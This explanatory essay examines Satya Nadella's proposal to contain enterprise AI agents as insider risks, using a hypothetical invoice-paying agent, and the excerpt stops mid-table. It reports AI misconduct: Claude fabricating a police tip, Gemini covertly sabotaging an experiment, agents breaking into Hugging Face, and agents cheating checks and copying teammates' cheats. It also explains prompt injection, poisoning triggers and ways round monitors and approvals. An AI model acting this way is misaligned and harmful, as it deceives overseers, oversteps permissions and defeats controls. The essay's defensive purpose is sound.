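# Satya Nadella's proposal to contain enterprise AI models as if they were compromised

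## Deciding what a compromised model could do

On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay on how companies should protect themselves from the AI models they use. Nadella compares a model to an insider, someone who already has legitimate access to a company's systems. He sets out seven principles (independent controls, containment, observing everything, verifiability, independent auditability, model diversity and incident disclosure) but doesn't specify a system that would put them into practice.

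Nadella tells companies to assume that a model is compromised and to contain it from the start. He does not define "compromised", and he uses it a little loosely. When he explains why a model resembles an insider, he writes that any capable actor "can make mistakes or be compromised", which treats the two as separate, but his containment principle mentions only compromise. Read strictly, the principle would cover attacks but not mistakes. He can hardly have intended that, because a wrong payment costs the same whether an attacker or a misread invoice caused it. It makes more sense to read the word broadly, so that a compromised model is one whose behaviour the company can no longer rely on, for whatever reason.

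In a hypothetical example, a company pays its suppliers using an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task). The agent reads the accounts inbox, looks up the supplier's bank details in a file that it can also edit, releases the payment and marks the invoice as paid. It handles one invoice a minute for eight hours a day and is allowed to pay up to $5,000 on each without anyone's approval.

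The company has to grant or refuse permissions, keep records, and stop the agent mid-task if necessary, all from outside the model. How much each measure helps depends on what has gone wrong.

### Five kinds of compromise

Honest error is probably the most common kind of failure. For example, the agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent it in June and again with a reminder in July. The second payment looks like an ordinary payment to a real supplier, and permissions do little except cap its size, since the agent's job is to pay this supplier. Records help most, because someone who compares payments with orders can find the duplicate and ask for the money back. Stopping the agent only helps if it keeps repeating the error.

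Some rough support for "most common" comes from Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the complaints, destructive actions in 17.2% and hidden backdoors in 0.4% (one complaint can carry several labels). About four in five describe no damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 describe something irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them. The counts also overrepresent visible failures, because users can't complain about a backdoor they never notice.

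In a well-documented case of unintended action, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing on 18 July 2026. The model was running a test in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out, and one of those pages was a police page about the killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, the model filled out the tip form to say that it might have information, though it had none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of the perpetrator. The police later found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

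Permissions, records and the ability to stop the agent all bear on this case. Anthropic's instructions, as Bot Mutiny relays them, barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making "destructive" submissions, but they did not ban sending forms. The limit was therefore a sentence in a prompt, and it depended on how the model interpreted "destructive". A browser that refused to send forms would have blocked the tip under any interpretation. The record existed from the first night, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates its discovery in Anthropic's own test logs to 28 September, 72 days later. The police heard about the discovery only in October, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports their criticism of the delay. Stopping the model in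 time would have required someone to be watching, since a form takes only seconds to send.

It is less clear whether "honest error" is the right label for a made-up witness statement. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours it disclosed alongside the tip to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The tip fits that description badly, because no restriction blocked the form. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic named two recurring problems: "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither problem is quite a slip or a hidden plan. The difference between a mistake and a bad disposition is unclear even to Anthropic, which trained the model and holds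 all the transcripts.

Prompt injection differs in that it involves an attacker, who hides instructions in material the agent reads. For instance, an invoice might contain a line of white text on a white background giving new bank details for the supplier. The agent, its credentials and its tools are all genuine, and only the account number is wrong. Permissions help a great deal, because the attacker can only make the agent do what it could already do. If the agent could not edit bank details, the hidden line would have no effect. Records help if they preserve what the agent read just before it paid. Otherwise, an investigator can see the strange payment but not what caused it. Stopping one agent limits the damage, but the same invoice will work on the next one until somebody removes it from the inbox.

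An attacker could also tamper with the model itself, by changing either its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. A tampered model might pay invoices correctly for months and misdirect money only when an invoice carries a certain reference, so tests that never include that reference will miss the fault. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 technical report, found that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to trigger dishonesty well beyond the subject of the contaminated part. Permissions still limit a tampered model as well as they limit any other, provided they are enforced outside it. Records can expose the pattern once it has occurred a few times. Anyone who stops the agent has to stop every copy of the model, because the copies all carry the same fault, and restarting the agent from the same weights brings the fault back.

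The model may be working perfectly even when an attacker has stolen the agent's credentials or subverted its harness, the software that gives the model context and passes on its tool requests. Someone who controls the harness can change a request after the model has made it, and someone who has stolen the agent's access token (a digital pass, valid for a limited time) can bypass the model and send payments straight to the bank. The sign of such a theft is a payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's transcript, so a company that keeps only the transcript will miss it. Pausing the model will not stop a thief who does not need it, so the company has to cancel the token. Nadella asks for an emergency brake, which he describes as the power to pause or shut down a model, but it covers this case only if it also cuts off the access that the model was using.

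Finally, the model may pursue aims of its own. Anthropic published transcripts in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, covertly undermined an AI experiment it objected to. It replaced values that the training pipeline needed with zeros, let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Similarly, an accounts agent that disapproves of a supplier could mark its invoices as paid without paying them. This kind of compromise is the hardest to detect from outside, because the model can make its work look normal. Permissions still limit what it can do, but its own account of its actions can't be trusted as a record.

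So far, agents have rarely hidden their actions well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents from before July 2026 that combined overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 25 "if applied", and Anthropic's 72 days show that this condition isn't always met. Separate research on AI control deals with models that resist oversight more competently.

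A single payment to a stranger's account could result from any of the five kinds of compromise. The best argument for Nadella's blanket assumption is that a company can limit what the agent can reach without first working out which kind it faces. The company still needs that diagnosis afterwards to choose the right repair, since clearing a poisoned inbox will not fix bad weights and replacing the model will not recover a stolen token.

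### How far a model resembles an insider

Nadella takes his remedies from the way companies already handle powerful employees: establish identity, limit privileges, log activity, and create containment boundaries. Much of this carries over to AI agents. Like an agent, an accounts clerk has legitimate access, so a firewall against outsiders doesn't protect the company from either of them. Companies therefore have different people approve and release a payment, even without proof that anyone is dishonest. They give the clerk only the access the job requires (least privilege) and keep a log the clerk cannot edit. These controls transfer easily to a model whose inner workings nobody can read because they don't depend on knowing what the clerk is thinking.

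The comparison with human workers weakens because agents are easier to add. A company has to find ten people to fill ten clerk jobs, but it can run ten copies of an agent by changing a configuration, and they all work at machine speed. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on an unapproved board.

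Copies of a model also share its faults, which undermines one of the oldest insider controls, the second signature. If a reviewer misses one bad payment in ten, two reviewers who err independently will both miss only one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first with the same blind spot, the pair still misses one in ten. Nadella's principle of model diversity, under which no model verifies its own work, is a response to this problem. It helps only to the extent that different models miss different bad payments.

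Faults can also pass from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents, and found that agents copy a teammate who cheats to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no shared history, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents.

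Vaid tested only agents, and people pick up bad habits from colleagues too, so the experiments cannot show that a human team would do better. They do suggest that the company should keep the shared record of past work where auditors can read it and agents cannot. Agents that read the record can learn a cheat from it, even after someone has caught and labelled the cheat.

The comparison between a model and a clerk seems weakest on deterrence. Clerks stay honest partly because they could be dismissed or prosecuted, and a model has no job or liberty to lose. Threats still have some use, though. Kouremetis, at the security firm Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts audited one by one. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the harshest instructions, which listed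 the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Because the list and the warning came together, it is hard to know how much of the drop came from deterrence and how much from clearer rules. Eight models still cheated their way to a pass. Four cheated more under a stricter prompt than without it, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A company could reasonably add such a warning to its invoice agent's instructions, but could not reasonably count it as a limit on what the agent could do.

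In some respects, an AI agent is easier to manage than a human insider. An employer can put an agent through ten thousand rehearsals before deploying it, which is impossible with a job candidate. The employer can also record everything the agent does and suspend it mid-task, without the objections or damage to morale that would follow from treating employees this way. The comparison with a human insider therefore understates how much testing and recording an employer can do, as well as how fast and uniformly agents can fail.

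### Whether the choice of model still matters

Figures from Gray Swan, an AI security firm, suggest that a company would be unwise to simply buy the cheapest model, even if it trusts none of them. The firm's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates across the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. "Cheating" here includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing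 a report.

The invoice agent handles 480 invoices a day. If the listed rates carried over to invoices, the best model, at 0.8%, would misbehave about four times a day, and the worst about 300 times. These figures are not forecasts, because Gray Swan picks scenarios in which cheating is possible, and most invoices offer no such opening. But even if the true rates were a hundred times lower, the best model would still misbehave about once every 26 working days, and the worst about three times a day. A company could properly investigate one incident every 26 days, but three a day would overwhelm its reviewers, and controls that depend on human attention tend to fail once alarms become routine. The choice of model therefore matters because it determines how often the controls have to work.

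A model's rank does not change how much the agent could do if compromised, and the ranking is less certain than the headline numbers suggest. The interval around Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order also changes with the hazard. On prompt injection, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, while attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The prompt injection ranking may be more relevant for an agent that routinely opens attachments from outsiders. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

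The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower spread in its cybersecurity tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. It counts it as cheating when a model leaves the scope of a task or takes a prohibited action. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. It tested older models on different tasks, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other, but a score from one kind of work may not hold for another. Vaid's results also suggest that a model with a good score on its own may behave quite differently alongside a teammate that cheats.

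Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that "you want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default". This is compatible with Nadella's position if companies treat a good alignment score as a reason to expect fewer incidents, but never as a reason to give the agent more access.

### What the invoice agent could do before any control

Exposure is the most harm an agent could do before its limits or its operators stop it. Financial exposure is the number of payments per minute, times the minutes until someone steps in, times the largest payment allowed. This assumes the worst case, in which every payment is for the full $5,000 limit and goes to the wrong place.

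| Working time before anyone stops the agent | Payments | Most money lost |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 | $5,000 |
| One hour | 60 | $300,000 |
| One day (eight hours) | 480 | $2.4 million |
| One week (five days) | 2,400 | $12 million |

The delay in the Philadelphia case lasted 50 working days, which would come to $120 million. A real company would notice earlier, if only because its suppliers would call, but it would then be relying on them for monitoring.

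The table's figures hold only if something outside the model enforces both the $5,000 ceiling and the limit of one payment a minute. If the ceiling is only a line in the agent's instructions, a compromised model can ignore it, and the only limit is the account balance. If one payment a minute is just the agent's usual speed, a thief with its access token can make payments faster. Each additional copy of the agent adds the same potential loss again.

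Some of the damage the agent could do would not appear among its own payments. It can read every supplier's bank details and prices, so it can leak them. It can mark an unpaid invoice as paid, which corrupts the ledger people would use to find the fault. It can split a $20,000 invoice into four $5,000 payments to avoid the approval the full sum would need. Its ability to edit the supplier file is probably the worst risk. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number on Monday and the company shuts the agent down on Tuesday. If a manager correctly approves a genuine $80,000 invoice from that supplier on Friday, the money still goes to the account the agent entered.

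## Setting permissions outside the model

Nadella wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. He traces this to a 1970s security principle that no program should be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. He names no source, but his wording closely matches a study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force.

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the threat from a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could write programs. That is close to what Nadella calls an insider risk. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what the user may do. The list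 works like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permitted operations in the cells. In the invoice agent's row, the cell for the supplier file would contain "read" but not "write".

Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It has to run on every request, because any program exempt from it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. It has to be tamper-proof. It also has to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case. A Honeywell operating system of the time met none of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check when working on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor because it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions,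 and testers had already broken into it several times.

Nadella's version of the principle requires that the check can't be bypassed or tampered with, but omits Anderson's requirement that it be small enough to test completely. This matters because the obvious way to check a model's requests today is with another model, and nobody can completely test a network with billions of weights. Nadella does warn against using one opaque model to monitor another, and Anderson's size requirement is the best reason for that warning. However, a small check can only apply written rules, so it can compare an amount with a limit but can't tell whether an invoice is fraudulent.

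Four design rules from the mid-1970s make the idea easier to apply:

- Least privilege applies to the invoice agent as it does to a clerk. The agent has to read suppliers' bank details, but nothing in its job requires it to edit them.
- Complete mediation means checking every access to everything, and being suspicious of shortcuts that reuse an earlier answer. If a manager suspends a supplier at 9:05, a permission that the check granted at 9:00 should no longer count.
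- Under fail-safe defaults, the check refuses whatever no rule allows. A mistaken refusal comes to light quickly because somebody complains about it, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed for years.
- Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people, for the most dangerous actions. Two copies of one model would not count, because they share their faults.

Anderson doubted that anyone could add security of this kind to a finished system. Companies are now attaching agents to much older payment systems, so they have to put the check in front of the old system and close every other way in.

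### The path of one payment

Suppose the agent reads an invoice for $3,100 from a packaging supplier. The model produces a short piece of structured text naming a tool, the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. No payment is made until the software around the model runs the request. But if the model has a command line and a stored bank password, it can write and run its own payment program, with no separate step between proposing a payment and making it.

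The harness passes the request on. Harnesses often have their own permission check, but a harness is a large program that changes frequently and handles the same emails as the model. Such a check is also easy to switch off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent originally asked before it ran commands or changed files, but a single option, with "dangerously-skip-permissions" in its name, disabled all these prompts. The product also offers a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, but Anthropic describes it as laborious to maintain.

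The request should next go to a separate check that applies fixed rules and that neither the model nor the harness can alter. The check should rely on the request for as little information as possible. For example, it has to look up for itself how long a bank account has been on file, because a compromised harness can report three years for any account. If a model made the decision instead, text that deceived the agent might also deceive the reviewing model, and a rejected request might later pass with slightly different wording.

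If the agent already holds the bank credential, the agent or anyone who steals the credential can bypass even a perfect check by going directly to the bank. A separate service should hold the credential and issue an access token for this one payment after the check has approved it. Microsoft's security guidance for AI applications recommends short-lived, narrow tokens for each use of a tool and a list of authorised actions, with everything else prohibited by default. A thief with a permanent credential could take the whole account balance, but one with a token for a single $3,100 payment to a known supplier would gain almost nothing, even if nobody cancelled it in time.

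Finally, the payment system sends the money. It should accept only requests that carry such a token, refuse a token it has already processed, and pay the exact amount to the exact account that the check approved. Otherwise the harness could change the details after approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Wang on this problem, known as "approval laundering", in which the system carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

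One company may supply the model, the harness and the check. Keeping them as separate programs still helps against an attacker who controls only an email, because the email can't rewrite the check. Separation helps much less against a bad update or a break-in at the supplier, which could alter the model and the check together. Anderson saw the same problem with manufacturers that maintained their own operating systems, because customers couldn't be sure that nobody had inserted a "trap door" to suspend the controls.

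Nadella's principle of independent controls is that organisations should be able to decide for themselves what a model can access. The principle does not require the enforcing software to come from someone other than the model's supplier. A company that followed Microsoft's guidance exactly would run the model, the agent's identity, the approval process and the logs on Microsoft's cloud, so it would depend on Microsoft to enforce the rules it wrote.

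### Whose authority the agent uses

Whether a request should be allowed depends on who is making it, and an agent could act either as the employee who started it or under its own identity. If it uses an accounts manager's login, it can do anything the manager can, including approve an $80,000 invoice, and the log will show that the manager made the payments. Microsoft recommends giving the agent a separate identity and sells a product for this called Entra Agent ID.

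A separate identity creates the opposite problem. If a junior clerk may pay at most $2,000 and the agent at most $5,000, the clerk can get past the lower limit by asking the agent to pay. To prevent this, the agent should have, for each task, only the rights that it and the person delegating the task both have. It could then pay up to $2,000 for the clerk and up to $5,000, its own limit, for a manager who may pay $100,000. If the agent works through the inbox unattended, the company has to name the person it is acting for, or only the agent's own limit will apply.

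A program with more permissions than its user can accidentally do things the user isn't allowed to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to the system folder where it stored usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

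According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not indicate which one it was using. Limiting it to the rights it shared with the user would have protected the billing file. But it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the user had no right to write to the statistics file either. Tymshare tried letting programs choose between their two authorities and soon found that some applications needed more than two.

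Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to hand over, even if they knew the file's name.

The invoice agent could work the same way. With each invoice, it would receive a reference to that supplier's account on file, and it could pay only that supplier. It would no longer hold a general right to pay or fill in account numbers itself. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents in general, and predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells security software, but the comparison is sound and, if anything, understates the problem. A language model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream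 of text, so it can treat text in the invoice as a command, whereas Hardy's compiler never treated the contents of a file that way.

### Tracking where the data came from

Permissions alone therefore do not stop prompt injection. Because the agent's job is to pay suppliers, it already has the permissions an attacker needs for any payment whose amount and recipient are within the rules. The payment request looks like any other and does not show that a stranger's email prompted it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that judging an action may require information that the action itself does not contain.

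*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps track of this information. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. Once the model has read an untrusted email, whatever it proposes next counts as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which words influenced it. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks the label and blocks the action if the label does not permit it. Other labels record who may read a piece of data, so that the agent cannot send it to anyone else.

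On its own, this rule would leave an agent unable to do much after opening its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model. It replaces the body of an email with a named placeholder, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the email. If the task depends on the email's contents, the planning model can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict that model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker might still cause a wrong yes, but can't insert a bank account number into the answer.

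CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published the same year, is stricter. The model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where every value came from. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas the planner in FIDES can open a placeholder and then work under tighter limits for the rest of the task.

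Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and an attack that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With the label checks switched on, none succeeded against any of the agents they tested. FIDES without its checks let 21 through, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. The cost appears in the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

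| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

For the invoice agent, the banking row matters most. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and after that the check blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended behaviour. They are right about the security, but the invoice agent's entire job is to read outside documents and make the payments they specify. Some of the other losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes with placeholders, and those losses shrink with better models. Switching to o1, an early reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%.

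*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) provides the best recent figures for CaMeL, from tests on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. Against CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against undefended agents. With no attack under way, CaMeL completed 24.9% of the tasks and the undefended agents completed 59.4%. Much of that gap is due to the models, because CaMeL needs them to write a program that runs, and one of the small models failed to do so in 68% of its attempts. CaMeL's designers built it for large hosted models, so a company that uses one can probably expect a completion rate above 24.9%.

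The same tests show that a control outside the model can still inherit the model's faults if the model writes the rules. In a defence called Progent, the agent's own model writes a permissions policy, and code then enforces it. These policies let through 676 attacks across 14 of the 15 models, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. The enforcement worked, but the policies were too loose in some places and too tight in others. In the two model families that came in several sizes, more attacks got through with the larger models.

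Xu and colleagues instead propose CapLite, which takes its policy from the tools' descriptions. The model must commit to every payment or message before it reads any outside data, and code then blocks any recipient or amount that the user's request did not state. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks. It would work poorly for the invoice agent, though. A request to "pay today's invoices" states no recipients or amounts, so CapLite would have to ask a person to confirm all 480.

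Kolluri and colleagues, who are mostly at Microsoft, have tried to reduce the number of such questions. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the rules so it can choose steps that don't break them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the average number of approvals needed across the AgentDojo tasks fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of the tasks without involving a person, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

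All of these systems trust the user and the tools, and none is meant to catch honest mistakes. If a trusted record contains a wrong amount, it will still be labeled "trusted".

### Rules for the invoice agent

The invoice agent becomes much easier to protect if the invoice is no longer the source of the bank details. The supplier file can count as trusted once the agent has lost the ability to edit it. The invoice then contributes only a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount, all of which the check can compare with the company's records. The rules might be as follows:

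1. The agent can read the accounts inbox, the purchase orders and the supplier file, but cannot change them.
2. It can pay a supplier only at the account on file. The check looks up the account itself and refuses a request that contains a different one.
3. Each payment must match an open purchase order and an invoice number that the company has not already paid.
4. Payments on one purchase order can total at most $5,000 without a person's approval, and the agent can make one payment a minute.
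5. Only two employees acting together can add or change a supplier's bank details, after one of them has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.
6. Payments to accounts that are new, or that have changed in the past 30 days, can total at most $40,000 a day across all suppliers and all copies of the agent.
7. The payment system marks an invoice as paid when the bank confirms the payment. The agent cannot do so.
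8. The check refuses everything else.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden line with an attacker's bank details, and the agent requests a payment to that account. The check blocks the payment because the supplier file lists a different account, regardless of how much confidence the model assigns to the new details. The blocked payment also alerts the company to the malicious invoice.

Suppose a supplier delivers 60 boxes out of an order of 100 and bills for all 100, at $4,500. The purchase order is for 100 boxes, the invoice number is new, the account has been on file for years and the amount is below $5,000. The check approves the payment, and the company loses $1,800. The company could add a rule that requires a delivery record, but the payment would still go through if a warehouse worker carelessly recorded 100 boxes. These rules only compare records with each other, so they can't catch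 a bad payment when the records agree but are wrong.

The $40,000 cap limits losses on days when the phone call in rule 5 fails to stop a fraud. A fraudster who has taken over the email and phone lines of several suppliers might persuade two employees to change the accounts. If each resulting payment is for $4,800, eight go out, for a total of $38,400, and the check blocks the ninth because it would bring the total to $43,200. Without the cap, the agent's limits would allow up to $2.4 million in a day. The cap will also delay genuine payments whenever many suppliers change banks at once.

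The cap works only if all copies of the agent share one total. If ten copies each kept their own, the real limit would be $400,000. The cap also does little against an attacker who plants an account and waits 30 days, because the account then no longer counts as changed.

Several of these rules require the check to keep a record of earlier payments. A check that examined each request separately would not detect that the agent had split a large invoice into smaller payments. Keeping running totals makes the check somewhat larger and harder to test, which makes Anderson's size requirement harder to meet, but a person can still verify a handful of sums.

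Someone at the company has to write the permission rules, and people do not seem to be good at it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote rules in advance and others approved actions case by case. In the initial sample of 94 people, the written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the true difference could be as small as 10 points or as large as 40. An accounts department would probably do better than these volunteers if it tested its rules on last year's invoices before relying on them, and the result is a good reason to run that test.

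### What to ask a person

Some requests still need a person's approval, such as an invoice for more than $5,000 or a payment above the daily cap. Research on agent security tends to be optimistic about how reliably people will catch attacks at this step. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, report that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but they assume that a person would recognise and stop any injected action that needed approval.

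Human reviewers stop few dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which does not prove that they have stopped reading, since most of those prompts are probably harmless. But in a test that Anthropic ran with dangerous commands, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the software blog Hyrax. People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An employee who had to approve every payment by the invoice agent would reach 50 prompts within the first hour of the day.

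Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated review the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even by Anthropic's own figures, the classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine. It may well be a better reviewer than a tired employee, but it is a trained model that nobody can test completely. The invoice agent could use such a classifier as an extra filter after the fixed rules, but not in place of them.

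People also approve many overreaching actions when they see only a few requests, so fatigue is not the full explanation. In the experiment on permission policies, participants who decided case by case approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or about 40%. Part of the problem may be what the prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

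It seems better to ask fewer, larger questions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users, who approve nearly every individual prompt, reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people read when the question seems worth their time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a fixed quantity and considers where to use it. Prudentia applies a similar idea by letting a user vouch for a piece of data once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to verify a supplier's bank account carefully when it changes, and not to ask again about each payment to it.

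The company also has to decide what triggers a request for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Microsoft, in response to a US government consultation, argued for sending reviewers only actions that are high in impact or uncertain. Microsoft's guidance to customers similarly suggests reviewing high-impact decisions and outputs in which the AI has low confidence. Impact is a sensible trigger because the check can read the amount directly, but confidence is a poor one if the model reports it, since Nadella asks companies to assume that the model is compromised, and a compromised model can report that it is certain. In Prudentia, the labels on the data trigger the request, and neither the model nor an attacker can prevent it through persuasion.

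Attackers may target the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. The approval screen for the invoice agent should therefore take its facts from the company's records rather than the agent's summary. It should show the old and new account numbers, the date of the change and the names of the employees who confirmed it. The company should also limit how many requests one person handles in a day and hold payments beyond that limit until the next day.

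*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that no one who benefits from an agent's work should be the person who approves it. For example, a production manager who needs a delivery this week has a reason to approve the supplier's invoice without checking it carefully, so someone in accounts should review it instead.

If a company wants to exempt a supplier from approval, an employee with the authority to do so should add the exemption to the rules. The company should not automatically stop asking about a supplier after, say, 20 approvals in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against learning from past decisions in this way, because people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

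## Isolating the running agent from machines and networks

The check in front of the payment system only protects the company if every payment has to pass through it, and an agent that runs code can look for another route. Suppose some suppliers send invoices as spreadsheets in compressed folders, and the company gives the invoice agent a command line to open them. The agent can now write and run a program that searches the disk for saved passwords, connects to the database behind the supplier file or contacts other machines on the office network. None of this involves a payment request, so the company's payment rules never apply.

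The company therefore also needs a boundary around the place where the agent's code runs, so that the agent can reach the bank, the files and the other machines only through routes the company has set up. The boundary doesn't check whether payments are valid, so an agent inside a perfect one can still request a duplicate.

### What the agent shares with its host

Every boundary leaves the agent sharing something with the host, the computer it runs on. Code that escapes usually exploits a flaw in the shared part, so keeping that part small helps.

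Process restrictions are the lightest option. The agent runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices) blocks some of its requests. A container also gives the program its own view of files, processes and network, but the host's kernel still handles its requests. A small virtual machine, or microVM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software running the simulation to reach the host. The last option is a separate physical machine.

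| Boundary | What the agent shares with the host | What a flaw could expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and often the user's account and files | Everything on the machine | Almost nothing |
| Container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | A little setup and storage |
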